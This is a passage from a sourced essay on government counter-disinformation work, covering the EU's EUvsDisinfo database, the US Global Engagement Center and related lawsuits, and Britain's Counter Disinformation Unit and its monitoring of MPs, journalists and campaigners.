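Language was only part of the problem. Schenk (2018), in *Dutch Parliament Approves Motion Calling To Disband EUvsDisinfo*, reported that the outlets had quoted pro-Kremlin people and organisations or published critical opinions about Ukraine. Neither quoting a claim nor publishing an opinion amounts to making a false statement of fact. But European Interest reported that the database's definition included both false coverage and coverage "in line with identified pro-Kremlin disinformation messaging". Under the second criterion, an editor could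 list an accurate article because its message resembled Moscow's.

The publishers had received no notice and could find no clear way to appeal. The task force took the entries down after the publishers protested, but they also wanted a public retraction, and in February 2018 they sued. *Dutch Newspaper And Two Websites Sue European Union Over Fake News Accusations* (Schenk, 2018) lists their demands, which included permanent removal, a published correction and a penalty of €20,000 for each day of non-compliance. On 8 March, six days before proceedings were due to begin in Amsterdam, the task force announced that it had removed the three cases and admitted that it had wrongly listed the *Gelderlander* article. Lead Stories' *EUvsDisinfo Publicly Retracts Disinformation Labels After Lawsuit Threats And Political Pressure* (2018) reprinted the statement. The EU also softened its language about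 outlets in the database and promised better internal procedures. The publishers dropped the suit, so no judge decided whether an EU body may label press articles in this way.

That same week the Dutch parliament went further, but with less effect. It passed a motion stating that government bodies should not label publications as fake news, and urged the government to seek the abolition of EUvsDisinfo. Interior minister Kajsa Ollongren had supported the project but backed down after the vote, DutchNews (2018) reported. The other member states were not persuaded, and a paper from the 2018–2019 session of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, records that the task force kept its mandate.

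A third challenge went to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. Before complaining, the law professor Alberto Alemanno had asked the diplomatic service for documents on its definition of disinformation and on its partnership and reporting policies. The service replied that no such documents existed and conceded that its method was "ad hoc", according to *Is the EU Disinformation Review Compliant with EU Law?* (Alemanno, Brogi and colleagues, 2018). The paper argued that the database violated free expression and due process. The lack of written rules explains much about the Dutch entries, because staff had nothing to check a volunteer's submission against.

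Defenders thought the reaction was disproportionate. The Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group, a Ukrainian organisation, wrote that three mistakes in three years was "hardly a bad record" and that the texts dated from 2015, when the team was still getting established. Euromaidan Press' *Why are the Dutch demanding to shut down the EU’s only anti-propaganda* put the database at about 4,000 entries. Three errors would be less than 0.1 percent of that, but these were only the errors that three publishers with lawyers found, and nobody had checked a sample of the other entries. The defenders have a stronger case about harm, since the articles stayed online throughout and the publishers got their correction.

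People made these entries, but classifiers are trained on entries like them. In 2024 researchers led by João Leite turned EUvsDisinfo into a data set for training detectors of pro-Kremlin disinformation in many languages. If such a data set labels quotations and opinions as disinformation, a classifier trained on it will learn to flag quotations and opinions. A publisher can complain to an office about one bad entry, but once a classifier has been trained on that entry, a complaint won't undo its effect on thousands of later scores.

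### A counterterrorism office takes on states

In March 2016 President Obama ordered the State Department to establish the American counterpart, the Global Engagement Center, originally to counter the messaging of international terrorist organisations among audiences abroad. In December Congress widened its task to include propaganda and disinformation by foreign states and other foreign actors, and set the center to end eight years after the law's enactment. *Inspection of the Global Engagement Center* (2022), by the State Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), describes these changes.

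Congress made this large extension openly and by statute, so it is a poor example of mission creep. Both versions of the mandate confined the center to foreign propaganda. The later disputes were about Americans and allies who appeared in the center's data.

By 2020 the center had a budget of $74 million and spent $16 million of it on analytics, research and technology.

### The list of 5,500 accounts

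On 8 May 2020 the center's head, Lea Gabrielle, told reporters that it had uncovered a network of fake Twitter accounts built to amplify Chinese propaganda about Covid-19, and that links to the Chinese Communist Party were "highly probable". The transcript, the State Department's *Briefing With Special Envoy Lea Gabrielle* (2020), describes the method in unusual detail. Analysts examined the latest followers of 36 accounts belonging to Chinese embassies and foreign ministry officials. From March, the number of newly created accounts that followed them rose from about 30 a day to more than 720. Some accounts followed embassies as far apart as Manila and Ottawa. Two foreign ministry accounts had 3,423 followers in common among their most recent 10,000. Most of the suspect accounts had been created during Beijing business hours.

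This was a fair reason to suspect that somebody was manufacturing followers. It did not show which followers were fake, but the center then sent Twitter a list of 5,500 accounts. According to the accompanying note, which Taibbi quotes in *Twitter Files*, the accounts showed "inorganic behavior" and were suspicious because each followed at least two of the diplomatic accounts and "a good portion" were new.

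Following two Chinese diplomats in the first months of the pandemic was a weak clue, because reporters covering China, embassies of rival countries and aid organisations buying masks all had reason to do so. The clue about office hours was also weak, because Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore share Beijing's time zone, and many of Beijing's sharpest critics live there. Combining weak clues helps only if they are independent, and a person in Taipei who follows Chinese politics closely would match most of them at once.

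Twitter reviewed the list and disputed it the same day. The company found government bodies, non-governmental organisations and journalists on it, and some of the accounts had posted against Chinese positions, according to CNN's *Twitter disputes State Department claims China coordinated coronavirus disinformation accounts*. Internal messages came out after Elon Musk bought Twitter and gave Taibbi access to company documents. *New Knowledge, the Global Engagement Center, and State-Sponsored Blacklists* (2023) reported that the list included several Western government accounts and at least three CNN employees based abroad. *The Twitter Files* mentions Canadian officials. Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of trust and safety, called the list "a total crock". Taibbi warned that a third party had prepared the documents and might have left material out, but CNN's report from the time supports the main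 point that the list included government bodies and journalists.

The State Department stood by its analysis, telling CNN that the 5,500 names were a small sample from a set of nearly 250,000 accounts and that any sample would contain some authentic ones. That is a reasonable defence of an estimate, because the center could still have been right about a large fake network even if a tenth of the 250,000 accounts were genuine. But it had given the names to a company that could suspend the accounts, so it needed to know how many were wrong. It never published a figure. The center had used a pattern found across many accounts to judge individual ones, as happened with the bot detectors that classed members of Congress as machines.

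The center was right about the wider threat. The New York Times (2020) found further signs in June that fake accounts were amplifying pro-Beijing messages, and Twitter soon removed a Chinese influence network. Twitter said this network was unrelated to the State Department's list, according to DispatchLIVE's *Twitter takes down Beijing-backed coronavirus influence operation* (2020). Twitter is not an ideal judge either. The *Times* noted that when Twitter suspended more than 200,000 accounts in 2019 as a Chinese state operation, it said little about how it had reached that conclusion.

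Other lists had similar weaknesses. The center asked Twitter to review 499 accounts as foreign disinformation, for reasons that included using the messaging app Signal and posting the hashtag #IraniansDebateWithBiden. In June 2021 the Digital Forensic Research Lab, a research group at the Atlantic Council that received money from the center, sent Twitter about 40,000 accounts that it suspected of working for India's ruling party. Roth checked some and replied that "virtually all appear to be real people". Many were Americans with no connection to India. The lab's director later said it had not published the findings because it lacked confidence in them, but Twitter already had the names.

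The center's reports could also tie people to a foreign state on thin evidence. One Twitter employee complained that the center's report on France treated membership of the yellow vest protest movement as a sign of alignment with Russia. Its best-known report, on the "ecosystem" of Russian propaganda, included groups that "generate their own momentum" alongside outlets with documented links to the Russian state. The inspectors praised this report as a success because foreign governments and researchers found it useful. A map of who repeats whom helps analysts understand how a story travels, but it is a bad basis for asking a platform to act against anyone on it.

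### What the inspectors found

In September 2022, the Inspector General reported that 117 of the center's 167 staff were contractors. The division that ran its data analysis consisted of 43 contractors under an acting supervisor who also oversaw six other divisions. Staff told the inspectors they were uneasy that contractors decided to publish reports without a government employee's approval.

The center operated two analytics platforms, one for US agencies and one for foreign partners, without the required risk assessments or authorizations. It had therefore not completed privacy impact assessments, which would have shown how the platforms handled personal data. The officers responsible for the platforms' security did not know that the center had two platforms. The center's leaders also could not tell whether they were meeting their goals, because most of the evaluations they commissioned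 dealt with counterterrorism, the subject of only two of the center's ten objectives.

Users disagreed about the analysts' work. One office praised a report on troll farms in El Salvador. Another agency found a report on the origins of Covid-19 so short of context that it asked a different part of the center for two pages explaining the data. The inspectors were more positive about the center as a whole, finding that its offices generally gave effective support to other parts of government. They singled out its help to countries facing Russian-linked disinformation around elections.

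The center accepted all 18 recommendations, which dealt with contracts, security, planning and records. None required it to measure how often it wrongly identified an account, so it could have followed them all and still sent Twitter the list of 5,500 accounts.

### Ratings of American news sites, and closure

The longest-lasting complaint concerned tools that the center funded or promoted. Two conservative American outlets, the Daily Wire and the Federalist, received low marks from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, and from the Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation that scores outlets for disinformation risk. The Federalist (2026) says that the low marks cost both outlets advertising revenue, and that documents from its lawsuit showed the center promoting the raters to technology companies and foreign governments.

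Lawfare, a legal publication, says the center supported foreign-focused work. If so, the center may have stayed within its mandate when it paid for a product whose maker then rated American outlets too. Mission creep could plausibly happen this way, because a government that funds a general tool for use abroad does not control who uses it at home. But the litigation never established how much of the lost revenue, if any, was due to the center.

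Congress let the center's authority expire in December 2024. The State Department moved some of the work to a smaller office, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed in April 2025, calling it part of a "censorship industrial complex". That September the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which represented the plaintiffs, announced in *Prompted by NCLA’s Suit, State Dep’t Comes Clean and Ends Scheme* (2025) that the department was dismantling what remained.

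In April 2022 the Department of Homeland Security announced a domestic counterpart, the Disinformation Governance Board, led by the researcher Nina Jankowicz. The department described it as a working group to coordinate policy, but had published no charter, and critics assumed it would censor speech. The department paused the board after three weeks and abolished it in August. Jankowicz sued Fox News for defamation over its coverage, and Reason's *Judge Tosses Former 'Disinformation' Chief's Defamation Suit* reported that a federal judge dismissed the case in July 2024. The judge wrote that the board's objective was "fairly characterized as a form of censorship", but he was deciding whether a broadcaster could lawfully describe it that way. Nobody had shown that the board had examined or suppressed any posts, and it never chose any software.

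### Why Murthy v. Missouri failed

In 2022 Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals brought the largest American case about referrals, alleging that federal officials had pressured social media companies into removing posts about Covid-19, the 2020 election and the laptop of President Biden's son Hunter. On 4 July 2023 Terry Doughty, a district judge in Louisiana, restricted much of the government's contact with the companies. An appeals court narrowed the order and removed the State Department from it, having found "no indication" that the center's officials had flagged specific content for censorship.

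In *Murthy v. Missouri* (June 2024), the Supreme Court threw out the order by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing. To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. These plaintiffs wanted an injunction, which governs future conduct, so they also had to show that the same injury was likely to happen again.

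When an official refers a post to a platform, the platform decides what to do with it. Facebook and Twitter had their own rules on misinformation and reasons to enforce them, and they had often used their own judgement. A plaintiff therefore had to connect a particular official's request to a particular platform's decision about that plaintiff's speech, and show that this would probably happen again. The majority held that no plaintiff had done so. It added that many of the lower court's factual findings "unfortunately appear to be clearly erroneous".

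The Court did not decide when persuasion becomes unlawful coercion. Its reasoning on causation is sound, but someone whose post was removed because of a referral will still struggle to challenge the removal, since that person seldom knows of the request. Formal orders are therefore easier to challenge than informal requests.

The case went back to Doughty before the presidency changed hands. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order declaring that the previous administration had censored Americans, so the government was defending a suit whose central claim the president endorsed. The two sides settled. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree*, which the parties signed in March 2026, bars three health and cybersecurity agencies for ten years from threatening five named platforms with punishment to make them suppress protected speech. Particle's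 *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media* reported that Doughty had approved the decree.

The decree protects only the plaintiffs' posts, and it lets officials give platforms information that the platforms "are free to use as they wish". Officials could still make an ordinary referral, such as sending a list of suspicious accounts without a threat. The decree does not bind the State Department.

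### The related suits

The suit by the Daily Wire, the Federalist and Texas did lead to limits on the State Department. A judge let part of it proceed, and the parties settled on 1 April 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Daily Wire, Trump State Department Resolve Censorship Claims* (2026), the department agreed not to use electronic tools to "knowingly or intentionally suppress, censor, demonetize, or downgrade" protected speech by Americans or domestic media. The Federalist adds that the department may not fund or promote tools intended to do this or to fact-check such speech. These terms are much broader than the Missouri decree. But the words "knowingly or intentionally" matter for automated systems, because a classifier can wrongly flag an American's post without anyone intending it.

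Plaintiffs did worse when the defendants contested the case. In *Hines v. Stamos*, two of the Missouri plaintiffs sued the academics behind the Election Integrity Partnership, a research project that tracked rumours about the 2020 election. Doughty, who had issued the sweeping order of 2023, dismissed the case on 1 July 2026, after the plaintiffs had searched the project's files. Renée DiResta, one of the defendants, writes in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026) that posts by the plaintiff Jill Hines appeared in a single case file, which an analyst had marked as out of scope. The other plaintiff, Jim Hoft, had a stronger claim because researchers had recommended that platforms remove some posts from his website, but the files did not show that this had led to any restriction. According to Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed*, Doughty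 first barred the plaintiffs from refiling and then lifted the bar without explanation.

Two other suits have ended for now. Bloomberg Law reported in *Conservative Radio Host Ends Suit Against Stanford, Meta, TikTok* (2026) that the radio host Wayne Allyn Root withdrew his suit against Stanford University and several platforms in January 2026 but kept the right to bring it again. In the other, *Dressen v. Flaherty*, the court relied on Mark Zuckerberg's statement of regret about Facebook's handling of Covid-19 posts to conclude that platforms were unlikely to give in to government pressure again. Goldman, in *COVID Jawboning Lawsuit Dismissed (For Now)*, thinks the statement suggests the opposite, because Zuckerberg was giving in to the politicians then gaining power.

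By late 2026, plaintiffs had obtained binding limits only from an administration that already agreed with them. No court had found, after a full trial, that the center had censored Americans.

### The "GEC Files"

In August 2026 Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, published records that she said proved the center had used the Election Integrity Partnership to censor domestic speech. Her evidence was a set of reports that the center's staff had submitted to the researchers in 2020. *The “GEC Files” Don’t Show a Censorship Operation* (DiResta, 2026) replied that a congressional committee had released the reports almost three years earlier.

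Thirteen of the 15 reports named a specific foreign state outlet or proxy. The researchers raised nine reports with technology companies. Across the project, platforms took no visible action on 65 percent of the web addresses researchers reported, labelled 21 percent and removed 13 percent. DiResta helped lead the project and has an obvious interest in its reputation, but the committee that released the reports was hostile to the project.

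Rogers focused on one report. An analyst at the center had come across tweets about leaked video calls between left-wing activists and federal employees, which right-wing media presented as preparation for a coup. The analyst wrote that "potential nexuses with U.S. persons" ruled out further investigation, but passed the tweets to the researchers because foreign outlets might amplify them. Three days later the analyst reported that the Russian outlet Sputnik was amplifying them.

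Rogers calls this a way round the center's mandate, but it is better evidence that the mandate's limits were weak than that anyone plotted to evade them. The analyst recognised that the center could not legally investigate domestic speech and did not do so, but passed the speech to a group that could report it to platforms. Once foreign propagandists pick up domestic stories, an office that tracks the propagandists will keep coming across the people who first told those stories. A rule against investigating those people is incomplete unless it also covers forwarding their posts. The same problem returned in 2022, when the FBI relayed Ukrainian lists of accounts to platforms.

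The need for the work has continued since the office closed. DiResta notes that five days after Rogers published the files, a State Department contractor advertised for an analyst to investigate foreign propaganda and map networks of bots.

### Searching for foreign students' opinions

In March 2025, weeks before Rubio closed the center's successor, Axios reported that the State Department was using AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students. The programme, known as "Catch and Revoke", was meant to find people who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, so that the department could cancel their visas. The department has not published the model, its instructions or its error rate.

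This is a search for viewpoints, regardless of whether posts are true. Such a system can make mistakes, such as classifying grief over Gaza as support for Hamas, but greater accuracy would not protect students if officials treat opposition to the war as a reason for removal. The government responded that a visa is a privilege and that it was acting against support for terrorism and harassment of Jewish students.

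The American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association challenged the deportations in *AAUP v. Rubio*. At the trial in Boston in July 2025, an immigration official testified that analysts had gone through more than 5,000 names and written reports on between 100 and 200 of them. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles people it accuses of hating Israel or Jews. This is the best-documented method of selection, and it is much simpler than AI. As with the Dutch articles, outsiders with a strong interest in the conflict had chosen where officials looked. It remains unclear how many students AI identified, if any.

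On 30 September 2025 Judge William Young ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for their pro-Palestinian speech, and that foreigners lawfully in the country have the same free speech rights as citizens. His January 2026 order was much narrower. If the government changes the immigration status of a qualifying member of either association, a court must presume retaliation, and the government must prove a legitimate reason. Foreign students outside the two associations do not get that presumption. The State Department's promise in the Daily Wire settlement does not help them either, because it covers only Americans and domestic media.

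## Britain's counter-disinformation units, from 2019 to 2026

The UK culture department set up Britain's main unit, the Counter Disinformation Unit (CDU), in 2019. It could look at domestic speech from the start, whereas American law confined the Global Engagement Center to foreign propaganda. According to the UK government's *Fact Sheet on the CDU and RRU*, published in June 2023, the CDU dealt with content aimed at British audiences that posed a risk to public health, public safety or national security. That description covers a Russian embassy's denial of a massacre and, if read broadly, a statistician's doubt about vaccinating children.

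Ministers choose the topics, and after Covid-19 the list grew to include the local elections of May 2021, the COP26 climate summit, the Northern Ireland Assembly elections, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the death of Queen Elizabeth II, according to Big Brother Watch's *Submission to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's Inquiry* (2024). Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that wants the unit closed, calls this mission creep. The charge is hard to prove for most of these topics, because categories as broad as health, safety and national security can cover almost anything, but the Queen's death fits them least well. A disinformation report from that time included a post by the human rights campaigner Peter Tatchell about the erosion of the right to protest around the funeral.

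### Press officers, soldiers and contractors

The Rapid Response Unit (RRU) was set up a year before the CDU and worked from the Cabinet Office, the British government's central department. It followed news and social media for government press officers. According to Big Brother Watch's *Fact checking the Government’s ‘fact sheet’ on the Counter Disinformation Unit* (2023), the RRU's founder said its early work included getting official information about Syria to rank high in Google searches. From early 2020 the RRU spent most of its time on Covid. The 77th Brigade, the British Army's information operations unit, lent it soldiers. The government closed the RRU in August 2022 and renamed the CDU the National Security Online Information Team (NSOIT) in 2023.

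Most of what outsiders know about these units comes from Big Brother Watch, which published its report *Ministry of Truth* in January 2023. The group's director, Carlo (2024), set out the findings in a witness statement for the public inquiry into the pandemic. Carlo is a campaigner and some of the people in the files are her staff, so her conclusions need checking, but she often quotes official documents at length.

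Private companies did much of the work. The government spent about £1.5 million between 2020 and 2023 on contracts with Logically, an AI company that analysed social media for the CDU. It also paid Faculty, another AI company, £1.3 million for a year of technical support from April 2022. The Cabinet Office paid the marketing group Engine Partners £2.5 million for a "Vaccine Hesitancy Platform", which combined vaccination rates and surveys with social media monitoring. Engine Partners sorted people into those already vaccinated, those who accepted vaccines, those who rejected them and those who were undecided, and designed messages for these groups.

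### How a post reached a report

The Army's method, as a soldier who had worked on the Covid task described it to Carlo, involved very little technology. Each morning the team leader supplied keywords, which the soldier suspected came from that day's newspapers. The soldiers searched Twitter for them and took screenshots of posts by people who seemed British and unhappy with the government, such as Labour activists worried about ventilators. The project lead put the screenshots into a slide pack for the Cabinet Office, whose comments determined what the soldiers looked for the next day.

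Searches run this way will drift towards whatever the customer likes to read. The soldier said this was public opinion of the government's performance. He also said he had since seen evidence of a possible Chinese campaign to promote lockdowns, which his unit would have missed because it was looking elsewhere.

The brigade's work was plainly not confined to foreign accounts, although the Ministry of Defence called it "internationally focused" and said the military had never conducted any action against British citizens. The soldier said his colleagues treated any account as possibly foreign unless the profile gave a real name and a nationality. Few profiles give both, so the rule protected almost nobody. A presentation the brigade made for the Cabinet Office on 27 March 2020 supports his main point, since everything in it was domestic except one article from the Russian broadcaster RT. The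 ministry could reply that reading posts is not "action against" anyone.

The RRU used more automation. In November 2021 it paid £75,600 for a year's use of Brandwatch, a "social listening" tool owned by a public relations technology company. The software finds posts that match a query, groups them by topic, and can label them positive, neutral or negative, or as expressing anger, fear or joy. None of these labels indicates whether a post is true, so accurate criticism of a ministry and a malicious lie about it can look the same on the dashboard.

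Officials also paid attention to reach. The RRU flagged a *Daily Mail* article partly because it had 6,600 social media engagements, and in one report it picked out the "top tweets" about a newspaper story. Tracking reach makes sense if the aim is to know what the public is seeing, but it also means that MPs, broadcasters and columnists, who have the most followers, will appear in the reports whenever they join an argument.

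Logically sent the CDU a regular "Covid Mis/Disinformation Report" and a separate "Platform Terms of Service Report", which listed posts that might break a platform's rules. It is unclear how much of the selection Logically's software did. The notes Carlo obtained about one of her posts look like an analyst's work. They describe the post as supporting a "narrative" that vaccine passports are a form of mandatory vaccination, and add that it "speculates" and "distorts facts".

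According to the government, the CDU could refer a post only if it found that the post posed a demonstrable risk to health, safety or national security and broke the platform's terms of service. Nothing in Carlo's evidence suggests that software sent referrals by itself. Officials had trusted flagger status, which gave them privileged channels for referrals. YouTube reviews trusted flaggers' reports faster, and Meta passes government requests to specialist teams instead of its ordinary moderators. *Tackle government and internet company ‘censorship-by-proxy’ in Online Safety Bill*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, criticised the practice because officials could press companies to remove speech without Parliament deciding what should be removed.

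### The people in the files

David Davis, a Conservative MP and former minister, questioned the mathematical model behind the first lockdown. In May 2020 a CDU report named him among influential users whose posts were "highly critical of the government". Logically's report on disinformation about the 2021 local elections included a news story in which Caroline Lucas, then a Green MP, and other MPs complained to the Speaker about the prime minister's "lies". The RRU monitored two future prime ministers: Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, and Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, who had criticised the lack of support for businesses.

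The reports also included posts by academics and campaigners. Logically recorded posts in which Alexandre de Figueiredo, statistics lead at the Vaccine Confidence Project, which studies how to sustain public trust in vaccines, questioned the need to vaccinate all children against Covid. The government's own vaccine advisers had at first recommended against offering the vaccine to all teenagers. Another report included a tweet by Mark Johnson of Big Brother Watch linking to a petition against vaccine passports. The petition was on Parliament's website and had more than 275,000 signatures, and the government was still consulting on the policy.

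In March 2020 Jennifer Rankin, a *Guardian* journalist, reported that Britain had decided not to join a European Union procurement scheme. In a presentation, the brigade classed her report as a "malinformation" event, which it defined as "information that is potentially truthful but aimed at harming outcomes or personnel". The government confirmed her facts within days. Under that definition, even an accurate report could be classed as malinformation, and the analyst had to guess at her motive.

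According to Big Brother Watch's campaign page *Ministry of Truth*, the monitored speech included journalists' criticism of the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan and MPs' criticism of NATO. The page does not name the journalists or MPs or quote what they wrote, so readers cannot judge whether any post contained a false claim. Such criticism is normally opinion, however. Because the Kremlin also attacks NATO, an analyst who searches for a hostile state's themes will find elected politicians among the results, much as the European Union's database listed Dutch articles whose message resembled Moscow's.

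By the distinction used for the three invented cases, most of these look like mission creep, because the software or the analyst found what they were looking for, criticism of a policy. Julia Hartley-Brewer's case is an error. In October 2021 the broadcaster shared an article about ministers warning that unvaccinated pupils might miss lessons, and added a string of "No"s. An RRU report described her as a "known vaccine sceptic", although she was vaccinated and often spoke on air about the benefits. The report went to 64 officials in Britain and to counterterrorism officials in the United States. After she obtained the entry and hired lawyers, the government apologised, accepted that the description was "inaccurate and not impartial", and admitted that the unit had acted unlawfully.

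These cases cannot show how common the problem was. Big Brother Watch invited people who suspected that officials were watching them to ask for their data, and it published the entries that looked worst. The government's examples, by contrast, include claims that bleach cures Covid and that people should burn down 5G masts. Both kinds of material were in the system, and nobody has published a sample that would show the proportions.

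### Narratives or individuals

The government responded to the report by saying that the CDU follows stories rather than people. Paul Scully, a junior minister, told Parliament in March 2023 that the unit "does not monitor individuals", though the content it reviewed might incidentally include names and social media handles, according to Global Government Forum's *UK minister defends government’s rebranded Counter Disinformation Unit*. In the fact sheet that June, the government added that the CDU did not monitor political debate and anonymised data "wherever possible".

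The first claim can be true of the search but misleading about the result. An official who searches for "lockdown modelling" has not targeted David Davis, but Davis still appears in the report circulated in Whitehall. Someone who appears in five reports on five topics may see little difference between this and being targeted. The difference matters in law, because repeatedly watching a chosen person is a form of surveillance, and British officials need authorisation for it.

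The claim about political debate is much weaker. A petition to Parliament and an MP's criticism of government policy are political debate by any normal definition. The government also wrongly claims in the fact sheet that the RRU "never had any contact with social media companies". On 10 April 2020 an RRU official emailed Facebook to ask for the urgent removal of a post in which a courier described his route for delivering Covid tests, because the official thought it could put test centres at risk. Hours later Facebook told the Cabinet Office that the courier had disabled his own account. Big Brother Watch objected that the locations were already public and that only the courier's Facebook friends could see the post.

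### What the referral figures show

That email is unusual because it ties a referral to a particular post. For Davis, Lucas, Rankin and the others, the files show only that officials or contractors recorded their words. Carlo suspected that Logically had listed her radio interview so that the government could ask Twitter to act on it, but she says she cannot know. The government maintains that it does not refer content from journalists, politicians or political parties, but this exemption does not cover campaigners, academics or ordinary users. A minister described the policy as a "blanket ban" in an answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *National Security Online Information Team* (2025).

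A log entry can still cause harm. The Hartley-Brewer report gave dozens of officials in two countries a false description of a broadcaster. After the RRU flagged the *Daily Mail* article, which questioned the modelling behind Covid policy, the health department called it "misleading" in a tweet. Officials had worried that the article could "affect compliance" with restrictions, but in the emails they identified no inaccuracy. The department deleted the tweet before the newspaper published an article accusing it of censoring the press.

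Referrals also produced one of the few published figures that resemble an error rate for a government system. According to Big Brother Watch's *More than half of the posts flagged for removal by the Government* (2023), Twitter told the group that 58 percent of the posts it received from the CDU between November 2020 and February 2023 did not break its rules. By the unit's second test, that is a precision of 42 percent. Twitter's Covid rules were broad for most of this period, which makes the result worse. But the figure depends on Twitter's judgement, and a post can be false and dangerous without breaking a company's rules.

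The government has claimed that platforms found more than 90 percent of its Covid referrals to be in breach. Both figures could be right if few referrals went to Twitter. If they cover the same period and every other platform agreed with every referral, Twitter received at most about 17 percent of the total. The head of the CDU said the unit was at times in "hourly contact" with Twitter, which makes such a small share less likely, but the figures may also cover different months.

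After February 2022 the unit turned to Russia. In an answer republished by Parallel Parliament, a minister told Parliament that it was working with the platforms so that they would "swiftly remove disinformation". The culture secretary also asked Twitter and TikTok to act against the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. By June 2023, the government said, more than 95 percent of referrals since the invasion had related to state-backed disinformation, such as Russian embassy accounts calling the Bucha massacre a hoax. If so, these referrals were much better targeted than the Covid work, because officials don't have to guess who is behind an embassy account. But the government did not give the number of referrals with this percentage, and "related to" could include a British user who repeated an embassy's claim in good faith.

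### The 95 percent fall

A different 95 percent figure comes from Big Brother Watch, which announced in June 2024 that referrals had "plummeted" by that much since it published its investigation (*Government’s secret counter-disinformation policies revealed*, 2024). Johnson gave the counts, which came from a freedom of information request, in an UnHerd article (2024). A minister supplied the next year's figure in March 2025, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2025).

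| Year | Referrals to platforms | Some events of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 779 | First lockdown |
| 2021 | 785 | Vaccination campaign, local elections, Afghan withdrawal |
| 2022 | No count given | Invasion of Ukraine, RRU closed |
| 2023 | 35 | *Ministry of Truth* published in January, CDU renamed |
| 2024 | 180 | General election, riots |

The 95.5 percent figure is correct for a fall from 785 referrals in 2021 to 35 in 2023. But the report came out on 29 January 2023, and without a figure for 2022, no one can tell whether the fall came before or after publication. If referrals had already dropped to 50 in 2022, the report would explain very little of the fall.

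Other causes are likely. By 2023 the pandemic emergency was over, and most of the earlier referrals probably concerned Covid. The unit could refer only posts that broke a platform's rules, and Twitter stopped enforcing its rules on Covid misinformation in November 2022. The group also counts the closure of the RRU among its successes. The RRU closed five months before the report appeared, although the group's researchers were already sending in information requests by then.

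Referrals rose fivefold in 2024, a year with an election and riots, which suggests that events drive the numbers. But they were still 77 percent lower than in 2021, and publicity may have made officials more careful. The department has also described referred posts as "examples of narratives", in an answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2025), so one referral may lead a platform to remove many similar posts. A fall in referrals also does not show that officials record the opinions of fewer people.

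### Who could check

Freedom of information requests about the CDU revealed little at first. Big Brother Watch sent at least 20. Departments refused 19 and answered one with heavily redacted minutes, and ministers personally approved at least 14 of the refusals. MPs asked 12 times about the unit's resources and 19 times how much content it had flagged, but got no answer. The department argued that disclosing even the unit's budget would reveal too much about its capabilities. The Information Commissioner disagreed and secured the release of the staffing and budget figures. In 2025 a minister answered a question about annual referrals in eight days, so the earlier secrecy about that number is difficult to justify.

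Subject access requests worked better. Under data protection law, people can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them, and Davis, Lucas, Hartley-Brewer and Carlo found their entries this way. But the right helps only people who think to ask, and the replies depend on how well the organisation searches its records. Logically gave Carlo a record of one of her tweets that it had sent to the culture department, but the department did not disclose that record when she asked for the same data.

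Privacy safeguards can weaken this check. Under its newer policy, NSOIT must reduce the personal data in its records. That protects people whose names do not need to be there, but fewer of them will be able to find out that an official copied their words. Keeping a log with a random sample of entries for an independent inspector would avoid the conflict.

The policy also restricts staff to public posts, requires them to search for content rather than particular people, and requires ministers' agreement for sustained monitoring of a topic. Ministers dropped public health from the stated remit when they renamed the unit. Big Brother Watch objects that the policy hardly mentions national security and promises only to avoid "genuine" political debate, without defining the word. An official could decide that a debate was not genuine because a hostile campaign had stirred it up.

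The Information Commissioner's Office opened an inquiry into the Counter Disinformation Unit (CDU) after a newspaper report in June 2023 and closed it on 2 August without action (ICO, 2023). The investigator noted that the unit had a privacy notice, an impact assessment, a contract with its supplier and a rule on how long to keep data. She based the decision on the department's answers, and her letter mentions no examination of the unit's reports. The Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the spy agencies, asked to add the CDU to its remit, but the government refused. In March 2024 another committee called for an independent review within a year. The Labour government elected that July rejected the proposal, saying ministers' oversight was enough.

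No court has ruled on the units either. Gavin Millar, a barrister who advised Big Brother Watch, thought much of their activity was probably unlawful because "suppressing lawful political opinion, opposition or dissent is not a legitimate aim". But the group concluded that it was unlikely to win a case against NSOIT without someone who could show that a referral had affected them. The American plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* had failed for a similar reason.

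The Covid Inquiry had the power to demand the files. In March 2024 it asked Carlo for evidence on the CDU, which she had already offered, and she signed a statement that November. Big Brother Watch now says it watched that evidence "get buried". In the copy on the group's website, much of the passage on referrals is blacked out and labelled "Parliamentary privilege", the rule that prevents courts and inquiries from questioning what members say in Parliament. That is an ordinary legal explanation, and the redactions do not prove that the Inquiry wanted to suppress the subject. But the effect is awkward, because ministers had given much of their account of the unit in Parliament. The Inquiry also had a statement from a senior official, Susannah Storey, who wrote that the unit's main purpose was to understand disinformation, not to flag posts.

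### The 2024 riots and an AI platform

NSOIT's work during the riots of summer 2024 became public a year later, when Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the US House Judiciary Committee, released emails between British officials and technology companies. Attenborough (2025) reported in *Britain's expanding censorship machine*, an article for the Free Speech Union, that officials had flagged posts to platforms and warned that some content was "exacerbating tensions". The subjects included immigration and "two-tier policing", the accusation that police treat some groups of protesters more harshly than others.

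That accusation is a political opinion about police fairness, so officials cannot refute it the way they could refute the false claim that a named asylum seeker had carried out the Southport stabbings. There is a case for looking at such posts during a riot, since some may also call for violence. But "exacerbating tensions" is a much lower bar than incitement, and a truthful report of police misconduct would meet it. Jordan and the Free Speech Union both oppose British online regulation and had an interest in showing the emails in the worst light. The emails are still better evidence than the log entries from the pandemic, because they show contact with platforms about political speech.

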